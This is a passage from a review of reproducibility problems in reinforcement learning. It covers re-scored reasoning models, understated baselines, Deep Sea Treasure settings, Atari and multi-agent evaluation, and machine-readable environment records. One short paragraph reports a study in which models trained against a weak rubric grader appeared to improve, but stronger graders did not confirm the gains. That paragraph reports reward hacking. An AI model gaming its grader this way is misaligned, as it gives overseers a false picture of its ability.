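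They then scored published models under one protocol, using ten seeds for the small benchmarks and three for the larger ones. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, ran a similar evaluation with 32 attempts per problem. Both groups tested the following three models on AIME'24. All three started from R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger model R1.

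| Model | Published score | Re-scored with 10 seeds | Re-scored with 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

R1-Distill-1.5B itself scored 28.7 in the ten-seed test, so Open-RS3's advantage over it nearly disappears, while DeepScaleR keeps a gain of 8.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that DeepScaleR was the only model trained from an R1-Distill model that improved robustly. Two others, II-Thought and FastCuRL, improved on AIME'24, but their gains did not carry over significantly to the 2025 problems.

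This verdict may be too harsh on some models. Hochlehnert and colleagues compare the gains with the spread of single test runs, but averages of ten runs are much more precise. STILL-3 gained 6.0 points on AIME'24, and the reported standard deviations imply a standard error of about 2.3 for that gain. FastCuRL gained 4.7 points on AIME'25, with a standard error of about 2.0. Both gains are larger than chance would usually produce in a single comparison, though with this many models and benchmarks, a few such gains could still occur by chance.

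Gains held up better when training started from a base model. Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500, and Open Reasoner Zero raised the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 64.6% to 83.9%. But Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher than Oat-Zero, at 82.9%. Oat-Zero gained 7.3 points on AIME'24 but only 0.1 on AIME'25.

Re-scoring a model can raise its result as well as lower it. Tu and colleagues found that one Nemotron model from Nvidia scored 39.3 instead of the published 48.0 on the Minerva benchmark, but 85.7 instead of 79.3 on AMC'23. They attribute such mixed results partly to changes in prompt templates and dataset versions, which model documentation often does not specify exactly. As with Meta-World's rewards, no fixed correction can make the old scores comparable.

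The baseline can be wrong even if the trained model's score is right. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the untrained model's score in each of seven widely shared papers with official figures or those from *A Sober Look*, which Prabhu also co-wrote. Most of the papers substantially understated the baseline, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored below the corrected baseline.

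*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven, reported a baseline of about 49% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. The paper reported gains of 28.8 points with correct rewards and 21.4 with random ones. Measured from the higher baseline, these gains would shrink to about 14 and 6 points, but this calculation mixes two test set-ups, and the better set-up might also have raised the trained models' scores. Chandak and colleagues did not rerun the models, and they ask researchers to release trained models and individual answers so that others can check. Their critique is good evidence that the published gains were unreliable, but it does not show what the correct gains are.

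### Changing the grader

The random-reward experiment is also a controlled test of the grader. A random reward has the same average value for every policy, so it contains no information about mathematics. Any improvement must come from something else in the training or the test.

The template is part of the explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that the apparent gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B largely brought it up to the score it already achieved without a template. Meta's Llama improved little or got worse with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews three competing explanations for the Qwen result: a side effect of clipping in the training algorithm, earlier exposure to the test problems, and the strength of the starting model. It leaves the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. *Mirage or Method?*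 (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) connects such conflicting conclusions to how well the starting model already suits the task.

Training against a weak grader can also produce gains that stronger graders don't confirm. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models against a weak grader that checked answers against a list of criteria, then tested them with a panel of three stronger models, which did not confirm the gains. Reporting the training grader's score here is like reporting an Atari agent's clipped rewards instead of its actual game score.

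### Repeated runs in OpenThoughts-Agent

*Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenThoughts-Agent, a project that trains models to complete tasks by typing commands on an isolated virtual computer. Each attempt had one processor core, 2 GB of memory and 30 minutes. The grader ran tests and gave no reward if the agent ran out of time or memory or wrote a command the software could not interpret.

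A time limit set in minutes makes the environment depend on hardware speed, because a faster machine allows more steps. Such a limit may also have caused much of an apparent collapse in one run, where the average reward peaked at 0.51 and then fell to 0.14. By then, about 80% of attempts were running out of time. Among attempts that finished without an error, the average fell only from 0.65 to 0.54. The agent had learned to explore for longer, and a longer limit might have given a very different reward curve.

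Raoof and colleagues estimated how reproducible their training was by comparing three runs that started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and used the same training tasks. The runs differed slightly in when the researchers saved the model and, in one case, in the learning rate. Average scores ranged from 20.2% to 21.8% on the core tests and from 26.5% to 28.5% on the other tests.

Scores on individual benchmarks varied more. Scores on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified differed by only 1.5 points across the runs, but scores on benchmarks with 50 to 127 tasks differed by 2.7 to 5.3. When Raoof and colleagues tested one trained model twice, most scores changed by 0.3 to 3.7 points, and the score on one benchmark with 50 tasks changed by about 11. They therefore attribute most of the variation on each benchmark to chance differences between attempts by the same model (evaluation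 sampling), not to differences between training runs.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified and found that a single run's score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points without any retraining. Evaluation sampling could therefore plausibly be the main source of noise. If so, researchers can reduce the noise by testing the same model again, which takes much less compute than training another.

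Three runs are too few to rule out occasional training failures, and none was an exact repeat of another. The appendices are also inconsistent about the learning rate. One lists 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the main run, while another describes that value as the difference between the third run and the other two.

In the project's comparison of eight sources of training tasks, the best source averaged 21.7% and the second 17.4%, a gap about twice the spread between runs. The sources ranked third to seventh all lie between 15.1% and 16.2%, so another set of runs could easily reorder them.

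### Where the parallel with games and robots fails

As in other reinforcement learning, both the environment and the algorithm's code can affect results. Liu and colleagues found that five open-source implementations of PPO for language models divide the training signal by the length of the response, although the published objective does not. Each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer therefore receives a tenth of the penalty given to each token in a 100-token wrong answer. This favours long wrong answers, and researchers could mistake the growing length for more careful reasoning.

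An Atari agent usually begins with random weights and plays badly under any configuration, so an error in its starting score matters little, whereas a language model may already be able to solve many of the test problems before reinforcement learning. A poor prompt template can hide most of that ability, so the model's score before this training needs to be measured as carefully as its score afterward.

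The transitions are also much simpler when the model has no tools. The next state is just the old text plus one token, so nothing corresponds to a physics simulator or sticky actions. *RL in Name Only?* argues that this makes the decision process degenerate, and that such training does not really need the machinery of reinforcement learning. With tools, the setting is closer to a conventional reinforcement-learning environment, since the agent's commands change files and programs outside the text.

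Finally, seeds are usually used differently with language models than in the Atari and robot experiments, most of which trained a new agent for each seed. Hochlehnert and colleagues used their ten seeds to test one trained copy of each model. Their averages measure how well the released Open-RS3 performs, but not how much a second model would differ if someone repeated the training.

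## Surveys of what papers report

Most readers never rerun a paper's experiments, so they rely on its description of the task. Surveys can measure how often these descriptions omit a setting or conflict with each other, but only a proof or a new experiment can show whether the setting changed a result.

### Five descriptions of Deep Sea Treasure

The best solutions of Deep Sea Treasure are known, so readers can tell which differences between its descriptions matter. In the table, "not given" means that the written description of the task omits the value, though it may still be in the code.

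| Source | Grid | Treasure values | Time limit | Moving into rock or off the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task (2011), as described by Cassimon and colleagues | 10 × 11 | Original | 1,000 steps | The submarine stays where it is |
| *A Distributional View* (2020) | 11 × 10 | Convex | 200 steps | No effect |
| *gTLO* (2022) | 11 × 10 | Original, shown only in a figure | 50 steps | The submarine stays where it is at the border; rock not mentioned |
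| Kanazawa and Gupta (2023) | 11 × 11 | Both, tested separately | Not given | Moving into a cliff ends the episode |
| *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (May 2026) | Not given | Not given; front called "strictly convex" | Not given | Not given |

The first three grids are the same, with the sides listed in a different order. Kanazawa and Gupta's grid has an extra column, but this does not affect the best solutions, since the hypervolumes they published match the ten routes worked out earlier for the smaller grid.

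The time limits and collision rules differ more, but for the reasons given earlier they too affect only learning. Differences in observations also affect only learning. The agent in *gTLO* receives a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels instead of its coordinates, which makes the task harder to learn but doesn't change the best routes. Comparing learning speed across these papers would still be unfair.

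The treasure values change which solution is best for a given set of weights, so readers need to know which table a paper used before comparing its results with others. Kanazawa and Gupta sorted earlier work by treasure table and listed five papers under the original values and three under the convex ones. In *A Distributional View*, a baseline trained on weighted sums, with 101 evenly spaced weights, found eight of the ten best solutions. In *gTLO*, a baseline that also used weighted sums found only two. The *gTLO* baseline found every solution it could, because it was run on the original values, where a weighted sum can reach only the two ends of the front. The difference in counts is therefore not evidence that the first baseline was better.

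### The "strictly convex" front

The 2026 paper, *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, is the hardest to interpret. It states that treasures farther from the start have "exponentially higher values", which create a strictly convex Pareto front. These statements conflict in the usual terminology. On a strictly convex front, every treasure is best under some weights, so each additional step must add less value than the one before. Exponentially rising values leave the middle treasures below the straight line between the two ends, as in the original table.

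An appendix discusses the cells above treasures labelled 16, 19, 20 and 22. These labels match the convex values 16.1, 19.6, 20.3 and 22.4 with the decimals dropped, while the original table has a 16 but no 19, 20 or 22. The experiments therefore almost certainly used the convex table, and readers can confirm this in the published code.

The word "convex" alone would not have settled the question, because the paper also considers policies that choose actions at random, and with such policies the front is convex whatever the treasure values. *Dynamic Weights*, the 2018 paper that built its own map, complicates the question further because its treasure values also suit weighted sums but differ from those in the usual convex table.

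In its main comparison, the paper also starts the submarine in a random cell, whereas the other descriptions always start it in the top left corner. A policy can then head for a near treasure from some cells and a distant one from others. Its return is averaged over all the starting cells, so many more trade-offs are possible than the usual ten. The starting position is therefore a task setting that matters more here than the missing grid size or time limit.

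Not every discrepancy in settings is harmful. In *gTLO*, the new algorithm trained without a discount, while the weighted-sum baseline had a discount factor of 0.9. A survey of settings would rightly list this as an uneven comparison, but the discount did not change which solutions the baseline could reach. With the discount, the farthest treasure is worth about 18.6 with a time penalty of about 8.6, the nearest is worth 1 with a penalty of 1, and the other eight all lie below the line between them. A weighted sum could therefore reach only the two ends of the front, as it would without the discount. The discount may still have affected how quickly the baseline learned.

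### Papers that treat implementations as interchangeable

Before comparing the five PPO implementations, Hundal and colleagues reviewed the literature to check that researchers treat different implementations of an algorithm as equivalent. They already knew of some papers that did. In some of these, the researchers used code other than the algorithm's original implementation, and in others they switched between two implementations of the same algorithm within one set of experiments.

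To find more examples, Hundal and colleagues downloaded the papers accepted in 2023 at two large machine-learning conferences, 3,584 from NeurIPS and 1,865 from ICML. They kept those with "Reinforcement Learning" in the title and references to at least two popular libraries. In total, they identified ten papers from NeurIPS, six from ICML and seven from other conferences.

The 23 papers show that the practice exists at leading conferences, but not how common it is. Sixteen out of 5,449 is 0.3%, but that rate is meaningless because most of the 5,449 papers have nothing to do with reinforcement learning. The share among papers that passed the filter would be no better an estimate, because Hundal and colleagues built the filter from the patterns they were looking for. They also do not report how many papers passed it, so that share cannot be calculated.

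The filter could also wrongly exclude or include papers. A paper whose PPO code came from a single library could fit the first pattern but fail the two-library test. A paper that cited only Stable-Baselines3 may have counted as citing two libraries, because the search terms included both "Baselines3" and "Baselines", and any text containing the first also contains the second. Including too many papers matters less than missing some, because the researchers could reject irrelevant papers when they read them.

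Researchers who take every algorithm from one well-tested library may be making a fair comparison, even if none of the code is original. Switching implementations between experiments is more serious, because the code then changes along with whatever the researchers are testing. One of the 23 papers, by Raghunath and others, compared a single-agent setting with a multi-agent one and used a different implementation of SAC in each. The differences between the settings were small, and Hundal and colleagues argue that a change of implementation could easily reverse them. That is a good reason to doubt the comparison, but Hundal and colleagues did not rerun it, so nobody knows whether its conclusion was wrong.

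### How Atari papers differed

In 2017, Machado and colleagues reviewed how researchers had evaluated agents in the Arcade Learning Environment, which hundreds of papers had used by then. They describe five ways these evaluations differed, with examples rather than counts of papers.

| What differed | Practices in published papers |
|---|---|
| End of a training episode | Game over, or the loss of a life |
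| Choice of tuning parameters | On a few training games, on the whole set, or separately for each game |
| Amount of training | A fixed number of episodes, or a fixed number of frames |
| Reported score | Average after training, best policy found during training, or area under the learning curve |
| Added randomness | None, random no-op starts, starting positions from human play, or random frame skips |

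Only the first and last rows concern the environment. The others describe how researchers trained or scored the agent, and differences in these choices can distort a comparison just as much. For example, training for a fixed number of episodes favours algorithms that learn early. In many games a better player survives longer, so an agent that improves quickly collects more frames of experience from the same number of episodes, which widens its lead.

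The choice of performance measure can reverse the ranking of the same agents. In Centipede, Sarsa(λ) reached a high score early in training and then lost most of it, while DQN peaked much lower but was more stable. Sarsa(λ) looks much better than DQN if researchers report the best policy or the area under the learning curve, neither of which reveals the collapse.

Starting positions can change the highest possible score. A player can win 21 points in a full game of Pong, but not when the episode begins late in a game started by a human. Two papers' "Pong, human starts" scores are comparable only if they come from the same set of starting positions.

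According to Machado and colleagues, authors frequently ignored differences in evaluation protocol when they compared their results with published ones. One reason was that rerunning an older algorithm on 60 games takes a great deal of computing. Copying its published score avoids that work, but the comparison then depends on whatever protocol produced the score. Their review documents the variety of protocols well, but it has no counts, so it doesn't show which practices were most common or how many published comparisons mixed them.

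### Counts from 75 multi-agent papers

A later survey, *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022), does provide counts. It covers the evaluation methods of 75 papers published between 2016 and 2022 on cooperative multi-agent learning, in which several agents work towards a shared reward.

A third of the papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Many left out how often the researchers tested the agents during training or how many test episodes they ran each time. About 40% of the papers from 2021 had no *ablation study*, an experiment that removes parts of a new algorithm to see which ones matter. That was an improvement on earlier years, when very few had one.

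Gorsane and colleagues aimed to include all the popular and recent algorithms rather than sample papers at random, so the percentages are more representative of prominent work than of the field as a whole. The sample ends in 2022, and practice may have changed since.

Gorsane and colleagues then compared the results that papers reported for QMIX, the algorithm that appeared most often. Many researchers had tested it on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a benchmark of 23 battle scenarios, or maps, from a strategy game. On several maps, the published QMIX scores varied widely. On one map, MMM2, they traced part of the variation to different versions of the environment and different lengths of training. Scores still differed among papers that matched on both and on every other detail they reported.

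They attribute the rest to unreported implementation details or differences in evaluation. This is plausible, given how much such details affect PPO. But most of the papers used few training runs, so some of the disagreement could also be due to chance. Separating these explanations would require running the different versions of QMIX many times on the same map.

In their survey, Gorsane and colleagues also tested how the choice of maps affects results, using raw data published by SMAC's creators from five runs each of four algorithms on 14 maps. Across all 14, QMIX outperformed the other three algorithms, as SMAC's creators had reported. On a subset of six maps (two easy, two medium and two hard), QMIX was no better than VDN, an older algorithm, and VDN learned faster. Six maps is a normal number for a paper in this field, and there is no standard list, so authors could choose their maps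 after seeing the results.

This is direct evidence that an apparently reasonable choice of maps can change a conclusion. It does not show how often this happens, because Gorsane and colleagues present only one of the 3,003 ways to choose six maps from 14. It also does not show that any author picked maps dishonestly. The choice probably matters more now that many maps have become easy. By 2021, the best published win rate was close to 100% on most of the 14 popular maps, which leaves little room for a new algorithm to improve.

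### Checklists and code sharing

Conferences have tried to reduce omissions by asking authors about them directly. NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility programme in 2019, which Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2021) describe in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*. The programme encouraged authors to share their code, asked them to complete a checklist when they submitted a paper, and included a challenge in which other researchers tried to reproduce accepted papers. The share of accepted papers with a link to code rose from about half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019.

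This is a large change for one year, but we can't tell how much of it is due to the checklist, because the code policy began at the same time and no comparable group submitted papers without either. The figure also measures whether code was available, not whether anyone could reproduce the results with it.

The checklist had items for a link to a downloadable version of the dataset or simulation environment and for a list of the code's software dependencies, but no separate item for the environment's settings. An author could therefore link to MO-Gymnasium and list every library version, and readers would still have to search the code to find which Deep Sea Treasure map the agent had trained on.

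## Recording an environment's configuration in machine-readable form

Readers would not have to search the code if authors published their settings in a file that software can load. Cassimon and colleagues proposed this for Deep Sea Treasure in 2021. Their environment's `config()` method returns its complete configuration. They ask authors to save this output as JSON, a plain-text format for named values that most programming languages can read, and to attach the file to the paper as an appendix or supplement. A reader can then load the file and build an identical environment. Cassimon and colleagues prefer this to a table in a PDF because readers can copy the JSON straight into their own code.

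### A file for Deep Sea Treasure

Suppose a researcher uses the convex treasure values and switches on the penalty for collisions. Without the display settings, the file would look roughly like this, where the dots stand for the seven treasures between the second and the last:

```
{
  "treasure_values": [
    [[0, 1], 0.7],
    [[1, 2], 8.2],
    ...
    [[9, 10], 23.7]
  ],
  "implicit_collision_constraint": true,
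  "acceleration_levels": [1, 2, 3],
  "max_velocity": 5,
  "max_steps": 1000
}
```

Each entry in `treasure_values` gives a treasure's column, row and value. The positions matter because, according to the package documentation on PyPI, the same list also determines the shape of the seabed. The environment's constructor accepts a dictionary of settings, so a reader can rebuild the environment in two lines:

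```
with open("config.json") as file:
    env = DeepSeaTreasureV0(json.load(file))
```

The constructor checks the settings against a schema, a formal description of what a valid file contains. This check can catch text where a number belongs, but not a treasure value of 24 that should be 124.

A file like this would have shown which treasure values the 2026 paper with the "strictly convex" front used. It would also help with the 58-treasure version from the 2022 survey. Cassimon and colleagues describe that version only in words, assuming that the 48 added treasures lie at linearly increasing depths. They do not list the values, so two readers could follow the description and build tasks with different best solutions. In the survey's guidelines, they ask authors to report results on the default settings but do not repeat the request for a JSON file.

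### Settings outside the core environment

The package divides the task between a core environment and two wrappers. In the core environment, the submarine accelerates and has two objectives, treasure and time. `FuelWrapper` adds fuel as a third objective, and `VamplewWrapper` restores the original task's four moves and coordinates. Each of the three has its own settings and schema. Cassimon and colleagues describe the output of `config()` as complete, but neither their paper nor the package documentation specifies whether it includes the wrappers.

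A configuration file that covers only the core environment could describe two very different tasks. With the default core settings and `VamplewWrapper`, the treasure worth 8 is eight steps away and the Pareto front has ten points. With `FuelWrapper` instead, the submarine can reach that treasure in four steps and the front has 26 points, including the idle solution. These are the package's two default configurations, so even authors who changed no settings would produce an ambiguous file.

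The file would also lack `fuel_cost`, which belongs to `FuelWrapper` and on which the paper and the documentation disagree.

Authors can avoid the problem by listing the wrappers explicitly, from the inside out, along with the version of the code:

```
{
  "package": "deep_sea_treasure",
  "version": "...",
  "commit": "...",
  "core": { ... },
  "wrappers": [ {"name": "FuelWrapper", "fuel_cost": [1, 4, 9]} ],
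  "objectives": ["treasure", "time", "fuel"]
}
```

The commit identifies one exact state of the source code. The user's program can read the package's version number and commit, so a script can copy both into the file.

The commit is necessary because settings don't control all of an environment's behaviour. The paper's formula gives a time reward of −1 on every step, but the documentation describes an exception for the step that reaches a treasure, and no option controls this. If that last step has no time penalty, every route improves by one point on time. The best routes stay the same, but their hypervolume rises from 22,855 to 22,979 with the original treasure values and a reference point of 0 treasure and −200 time. A reader who got 22,979 could easily suspect an error in the algorithm.

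The order of the objectives needs recording too, because the paper lists time first and the package returns treasure first. With reported weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the original task, the best choice is the treasure worth 124 if the 0.9 applies to treasure, but the treasure worth 1 if it applies to time.

### Version labels

The simplest machine-readable record is the version label in a name such as `Ant-v5`. Brockman and colleagues introduced these labels with Gym in 2016, and Towers and colleagues state that Gymnasium's convention is to raise the number after any change to an environment's behaviour. The label therefore identifies all the defaults, and authors can report it without extra work.

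An environment's version label is reliable only if the maintainers notice a change and decide to raise the number, which did not happen when the Humanoid models changed in Gym 0.21. The label also does not record changes made by the user, such as turning off the slippery ice in Frozen Lake.

If a program omits the version label, `make` selects the newest installed version and prints a warning, according to the Farama Foundation's source code. A program that specifies only `Ant` could therefore give the agent 27 observations where version 4 is the newest and 105 where version 5 is. `make` also suggests considering an upgrade when a program specifies an older version. This is reasonable for a new project, but upgrading would defeat an attempt to reproduce an old result.

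### Gymnasium's environment specification

Gymnasium can save more than the label. Every environment built with `make` has a *specification*, which the user can convert to JSON and back:

```
env = gymnasium.make("FrozenLake-v1", is_slippery=False)
text = env.spec.to_json()
same_env = gymnasium.make(EnvSpec.from_json(text))
```

The specification contains the environment's name and version, the location of its code, the time limit, its constructor arguments, and a list of wrappers with their own arguments. When `make` receives a specification, it builds the environment as usual and then adds the listed wrappers in order. Some environments apply wrappers in their own code. If those wrappers no longer match the saved list, `make` stops with an error.

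Rebuilding the environment also stops if a wrapper did not record its arguments, because they are needed to recreate the wrapper. JSON cannot store functions, so a researcher who changes rewards by passing a one-line function to a wrapper has to rewrite the function as a named wrapper with ordinary arguments before saving the specification. Even then, the file contains only the location of the wrapper's code, so the researcher has to publish the code as well.

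Omissions that produce no error are more dangerous than these failures, which are inconvenient but hard to miss. The specification has no field for the seed or for the versions of Gymnasium and the simulator, and it includes only the constructor arguments that someone supplied. If a user accepts the default of slippery ice, the file might not record that setting.

In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the default time limit is 500 steps. The example on the Farama Foundation's *Misc Wrappers* page shows this limit in the specification even though the user never set it. It is a *resolved value*, meaning the value the program used, whether or not the user chose it.

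The specification stores the limit on episode length as a single number, and `make` always applies it inside the wrappers in the specification's list. A limit that belongs outside an action-repeat wrapper therefore needs its own entry in that list. Otherwise the rebuilt environment will end episodes too early.

Authors should publish the JSON version of an environment's configuration rather than the readable summary printed by Gymnasium's `pprint`. The summary leaves out the constructor arguments, so it is the same for Frozen Lake with and without slippery ice.

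### Why unstated defaults matter

When a configuration omits an argument, the reader has to find out what the default was. In the MO-Gymnasium version of Deep Sea Treasure, the argument `dst_map` selects the treasure map. A user who wants the default convex map has no reason to pass this argument, so their program omits it. If a later release changed the default to the original treasure values, the same program would still run without an error, but the best solutions would be different.

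Authors can guard against this by stating the exact release, so that readers can look up or install the old defaults, or by writing out every value. The first method fails if the release disappears, and the second fails if the meaning of a setting changes between releases, so it is safest to do both. Cassimon and colleagues' package makes the second method easy. Its `default_config()` function returns a full copy of the default settings, so a user who edits two of them still has a file that contains all the others.

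### Old rewards as an option in Meta-World

McLean and colleagues kept both the V1 and V2 rewards as options in the new Meta-World so that researchers can compare a new algorithm with an old result using the same rewards as the old result. They no longer have to install the unsupported versions of Gym and mujoco-py that the old code needed.

This requires the maintainers to support two reward functions for each of the 50 tasks. It also preserves only part of the old benchmark, because the V1 rewards now run with newer simulator software. The rerun of Soft Modularization came within half a point of the published scores, which suggests that this can be close enough.

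A selectable reward helps readers only if the paper or its code identifies the selection. The examples that McLean and colleagues print do not do so:

```
envs = gym.make('Meta-World/MT10', vector_strategy='sync', seed=42)
```

The call includes a seed but no reward version, and the name `Meta-World/MT10` has no version number, so a researcher who copies this line gets the default rewards. If the published code doesn't specify the reward version elsewhere, readers have to find the right release and look up its default. Writing the resolved reward version to a file at the start of each run would make this unnecessary.

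### Recording the whole program

Another approach is to save everything needed to rerun the experiment, without listing the environment's settings separately. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec et al., 2024) contains nearly 25,000 training runs saved this way, totaling about 72,000 hours. Each run comes with the algorithm's settings, the exact versions of the packages it used, and the command that started it, including the seed.

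For runs from the CleanRL library, a small program turns a run's identifier into a list of instructions. These create a fresh Python installation, install the recorded package versions, download the training program and start it. In the example that Huang and colleagues give, the last instruction is:

```
python ppo_atari.py --track --env-id BreakoutNoFrameskip-v4 --seed 3
```

This line doesn't mention reward clipping, lost lives or frame stacking, but the record still includes those choices because they are in the downloaded program and the packages. This protects against the main weakness of a hand-made file, which is that its author can forget a setting.

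Configurations recorded as program code are hard to compare. To find out whether two runs clipped rewards in the same way, a reader has to study both programs and the libraries they call. If the configurations are stored as JSON files, a computer can list the differences in a fraction of a second. The two kinds of record serve different purposes, so an author can publish both.

Huang and colleagues also used their records for a controlled comparison. PPO normally learns from value targets that are partly its own estimates, and they tested using the complete observed returns instead. They took existing Stable-Baselines3 runs as the baseline, retrieved the code and command behind them, changed the calculation of the targets, and trained the modified version three times in each of 15 environments. It did worse than the original on Atari games and about as well on the other tasks. Three runs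 per environment are few, but the old and new runs share the same code and packages apart from the change under study, which is often not the case when baseline scores are copied.

### What Minari stores

Minari, the library of recorded episodes that contains the regenerated D4RL data, combines a specification with package versions and seeds. Younis and colleagues describe its design in a paper dated November 2026. A researcher can load a dataset and rebuild the environment that produced it:

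```
dataset = minari.load_dataset("D4RL/door/human-v2", download=True)
env = dataset.recover_environment()
```

The second line reads the stored Gymnasium specification, including wrappers, and checks the installed packages against the versions the dataset's creator required. By default, a policy trained on the data is therefore tested in a matching environment, and a researcher with the wrong simulator release can learn of the mismatch before publishing a score. If the test should differ from the data collection, for example when the recordings have random goals and the test has a fixed one, the creator can store a second environment, which `recover_environment(eval_env=True)` returns.

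Minari also stores a seed with each episode. If the user does not supply one, the recording wrapper generates one and saves it. Anyone with the same policy can then regenerate an episode, as long as they also fix the policy's random choices. This isn't possible for human demonstrations, because the seed doesn't control the person's actions. A researcher can still replay the recorded actions in the rebuilt environment and check that the same observations follow.

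Of these fields, only the dataset's identifier and the numbers of episodes and steps are mandatory, and Minari calculates the two numbers itself. A dataset can therefore be valid without an environment specification or a list of packages. This flexibility lets Minari also accept recordings from real robots and from simulators that don't use Gymnasium, but it means that a dataset's presence in Minari does not guarantee that anybody can rebuild its environment. Younis and colleagues acknowledge that reproducibility depends on what the dataset's creator records.

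### Testing new code against old code

Maintainers sometimes have to rewrite an environment because the old software no longer runs or is too slow. They can then use a *parity test* to check whether the new code still implements the same task, by running both versions from the same starting state with the same actions and measuring how far the results differ.

BuGhanem, Capuano and colleagues (2026), in *stable-envs-v1*, compared old and new versions of environments in a library that reimplements or adapts 80 of them to run quickly on GPUs. They gave both versions the same 20 actions and reported the largest error in any part of the state. They also compared the images the two versions drew, and the success rates of agents that learned a model of each environment from images and used it to plan.

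| Environment | Largest state error | Success, original (%) | Success, new code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 0 | 88.7 | 88.0 |
| PushT | 0.0000000000004 | 94.0 | 93.3 |
| Reacher | 0 | 80.0 | 79.3 |
| Cube | 0 | 74.0 | 71.3 |

The images were also close. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the largest average squared difference was 2.2, so a typical colour value was off by about 1.5.

This is good evidence that the new code computes the same movements over short periods in these four environments. BuGhanem and colleagues give no such figures for the other 76. They ran the tests with the libraries' default arguments, so the results do not cover custom configurations. They also give only one state error per environment, rather than separate errors for CPU and GPU physics. Success rates are slightly lower with the new code in all four environments, but they are averages over only three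 evaluation seeds, so the differences may be due to chance.

A twenty-step test is also short compared with episodes of several hundred steps. Small errors can grow quickly in physical simulations, especially when objects collide. If the error in PushT doubled every ten steps, it would take about 380 steps to reach 0.1. A longer test would show whether this happens, but it could also fail a good reimplementation, because harmless rounding differences can eventually produce different movements. For long episodes, comparing averages over many runs makes more sense.

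A thorough parity test should compare observations, rewards, terminations and truncations, and include actions that cause collisions and falls. When MuJoCo stopped supplying contact forces to Gym's Ant, the simulated body could still hit the ground and bounce, so a test that compared only positions and velocities might have missed the fault. Comparing the agent's observations would have revealed it at the first contact. A test of positions and velocities would also miss a change like Meta-World's, which affected only the rewards.

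### A complete record

None of the tools described above stores everything a reader may need. The table combines the fields they store with the failures found in earlier experiments and case reports.

| Field | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Environment name and resolved version | A program that requests `Ant` gets version 4 on one computer and version 5 on another |
| Environment package, version and commit | Humanoid's model changes in Gym 0.21 under the same label |
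| Every constructor argument, including defaults | Two libraries use different default treasure values for Deep Sea Treasure |
| Reward version, order of objectives and any weights | Researchers compare a Meta-World score on V2 rewards with one on V1 |
| Wrappers and their arguments, from the inside out | A limit of 100 steps allows 25 decisions instead of 100 |
| Time limit, its unit, and whether it terminates or truncates | Longer Atari episodes more than double the PPO score in Atlantis |
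| Starting states and list of tasks | One submarine starts in the corner and another in a random cell |
| Simulator and its version | Ant's contact forces are all zero |
| Versions of all other packages | The program no longer runs, or uses a newer library's defaults |
| Separate seeds for the environment, exploration and network weights | "Seed 42" fixes the slips on the ice but not the agent's exploratory moves |
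| Version of any recorded data, with its reference returns | Researchers compare Decision Transformer on version 2 of D4RL with CQL on version 0 |
| Test configuration and scoring rule | One paper reports the best evaluation and another the last |
| Algorithm code, settings and starting command | Two implementations of DDPG favour different network sizes |
| Hardware, drivers and number of parallel processes | A limit of 30 minutes allows more steps on a faster machine |

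The last two rows record the algorithm's settings and the seed for its network weights, which are not part of the environment. A reader needs them to repeat the whole experiment but can ignore them when testing a new algorithm on the same task.

Ideally, the training program writes the configuration file when a run starts, using the environment the agent will train in. A file created afterwards from a fresh environment may miss a wrapper that the training script added or a setting that the author changed between runs. Each run also needs its own file unless the author can confirm that all the runs used identical settings.

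### Problems a record cannot solve

Recording the simulator's release removes one source of variation, but Younis and colleagues point out that a record cannot make a nondeterministic simulator deterministic. Gymnasium's specification has a field that marks an environment as nondeterministic, so readers at least know not to expect identical episodes.

Differences in hardware also make results harder to reproduce. BuGhanem and colleagues name the processor, GPU and driver they used, so readers can judge whether a difference in speed or rounding is surprising. However, readers may not have access to the same equipment.

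A list of package versions also doesn't preserve the packages themselves. If PCGrad's original scores came from a lost version of Meta-World, as McLean and colleagues suspect, knowing the version number would not help. Authors can reduce this risk by archiving the code. Cassimon and colleagues deposited theirs with Zenodo, a public research archive that gives each deposit a permanent identifier. Archiving is harder for software whose licence forbids redistribution, and impossible for an environment that someone else can change at any time. Minari, for instance, includes recorded demonstrations of people using real websites, but the websites themselves may change or disappear.

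A configuration record also preserves any faults in the environment. If a researcher records that an agent trained on Ant version 2 with MuJoCo 2.0, a reader can rebuild the environment exactly, including its 84 contact-force inputs that are always zero. The reader can then check the published score and measure how the fault affected it, but the score is still not a valid measure of how well the algorithm controls an ant that can sense contact with the ground. A parity test between old and new code would not reveal the fault if both shared it.

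### Evidence that records improve reproduction

Neither Cassimon and colleagues nor Younis and colleagues measured whether machine-readable records raise the rate of successful reproduction. Cassimon and colleagues trained no agents, and Younis and colleagues tested the regenerated data by checking that standard algorithms can learn from it. The PPO comparison in *Open RL Benchmark* shows that researchers can build on recorded runs, but not how many of the 25,000 runs an outsider could repeat.

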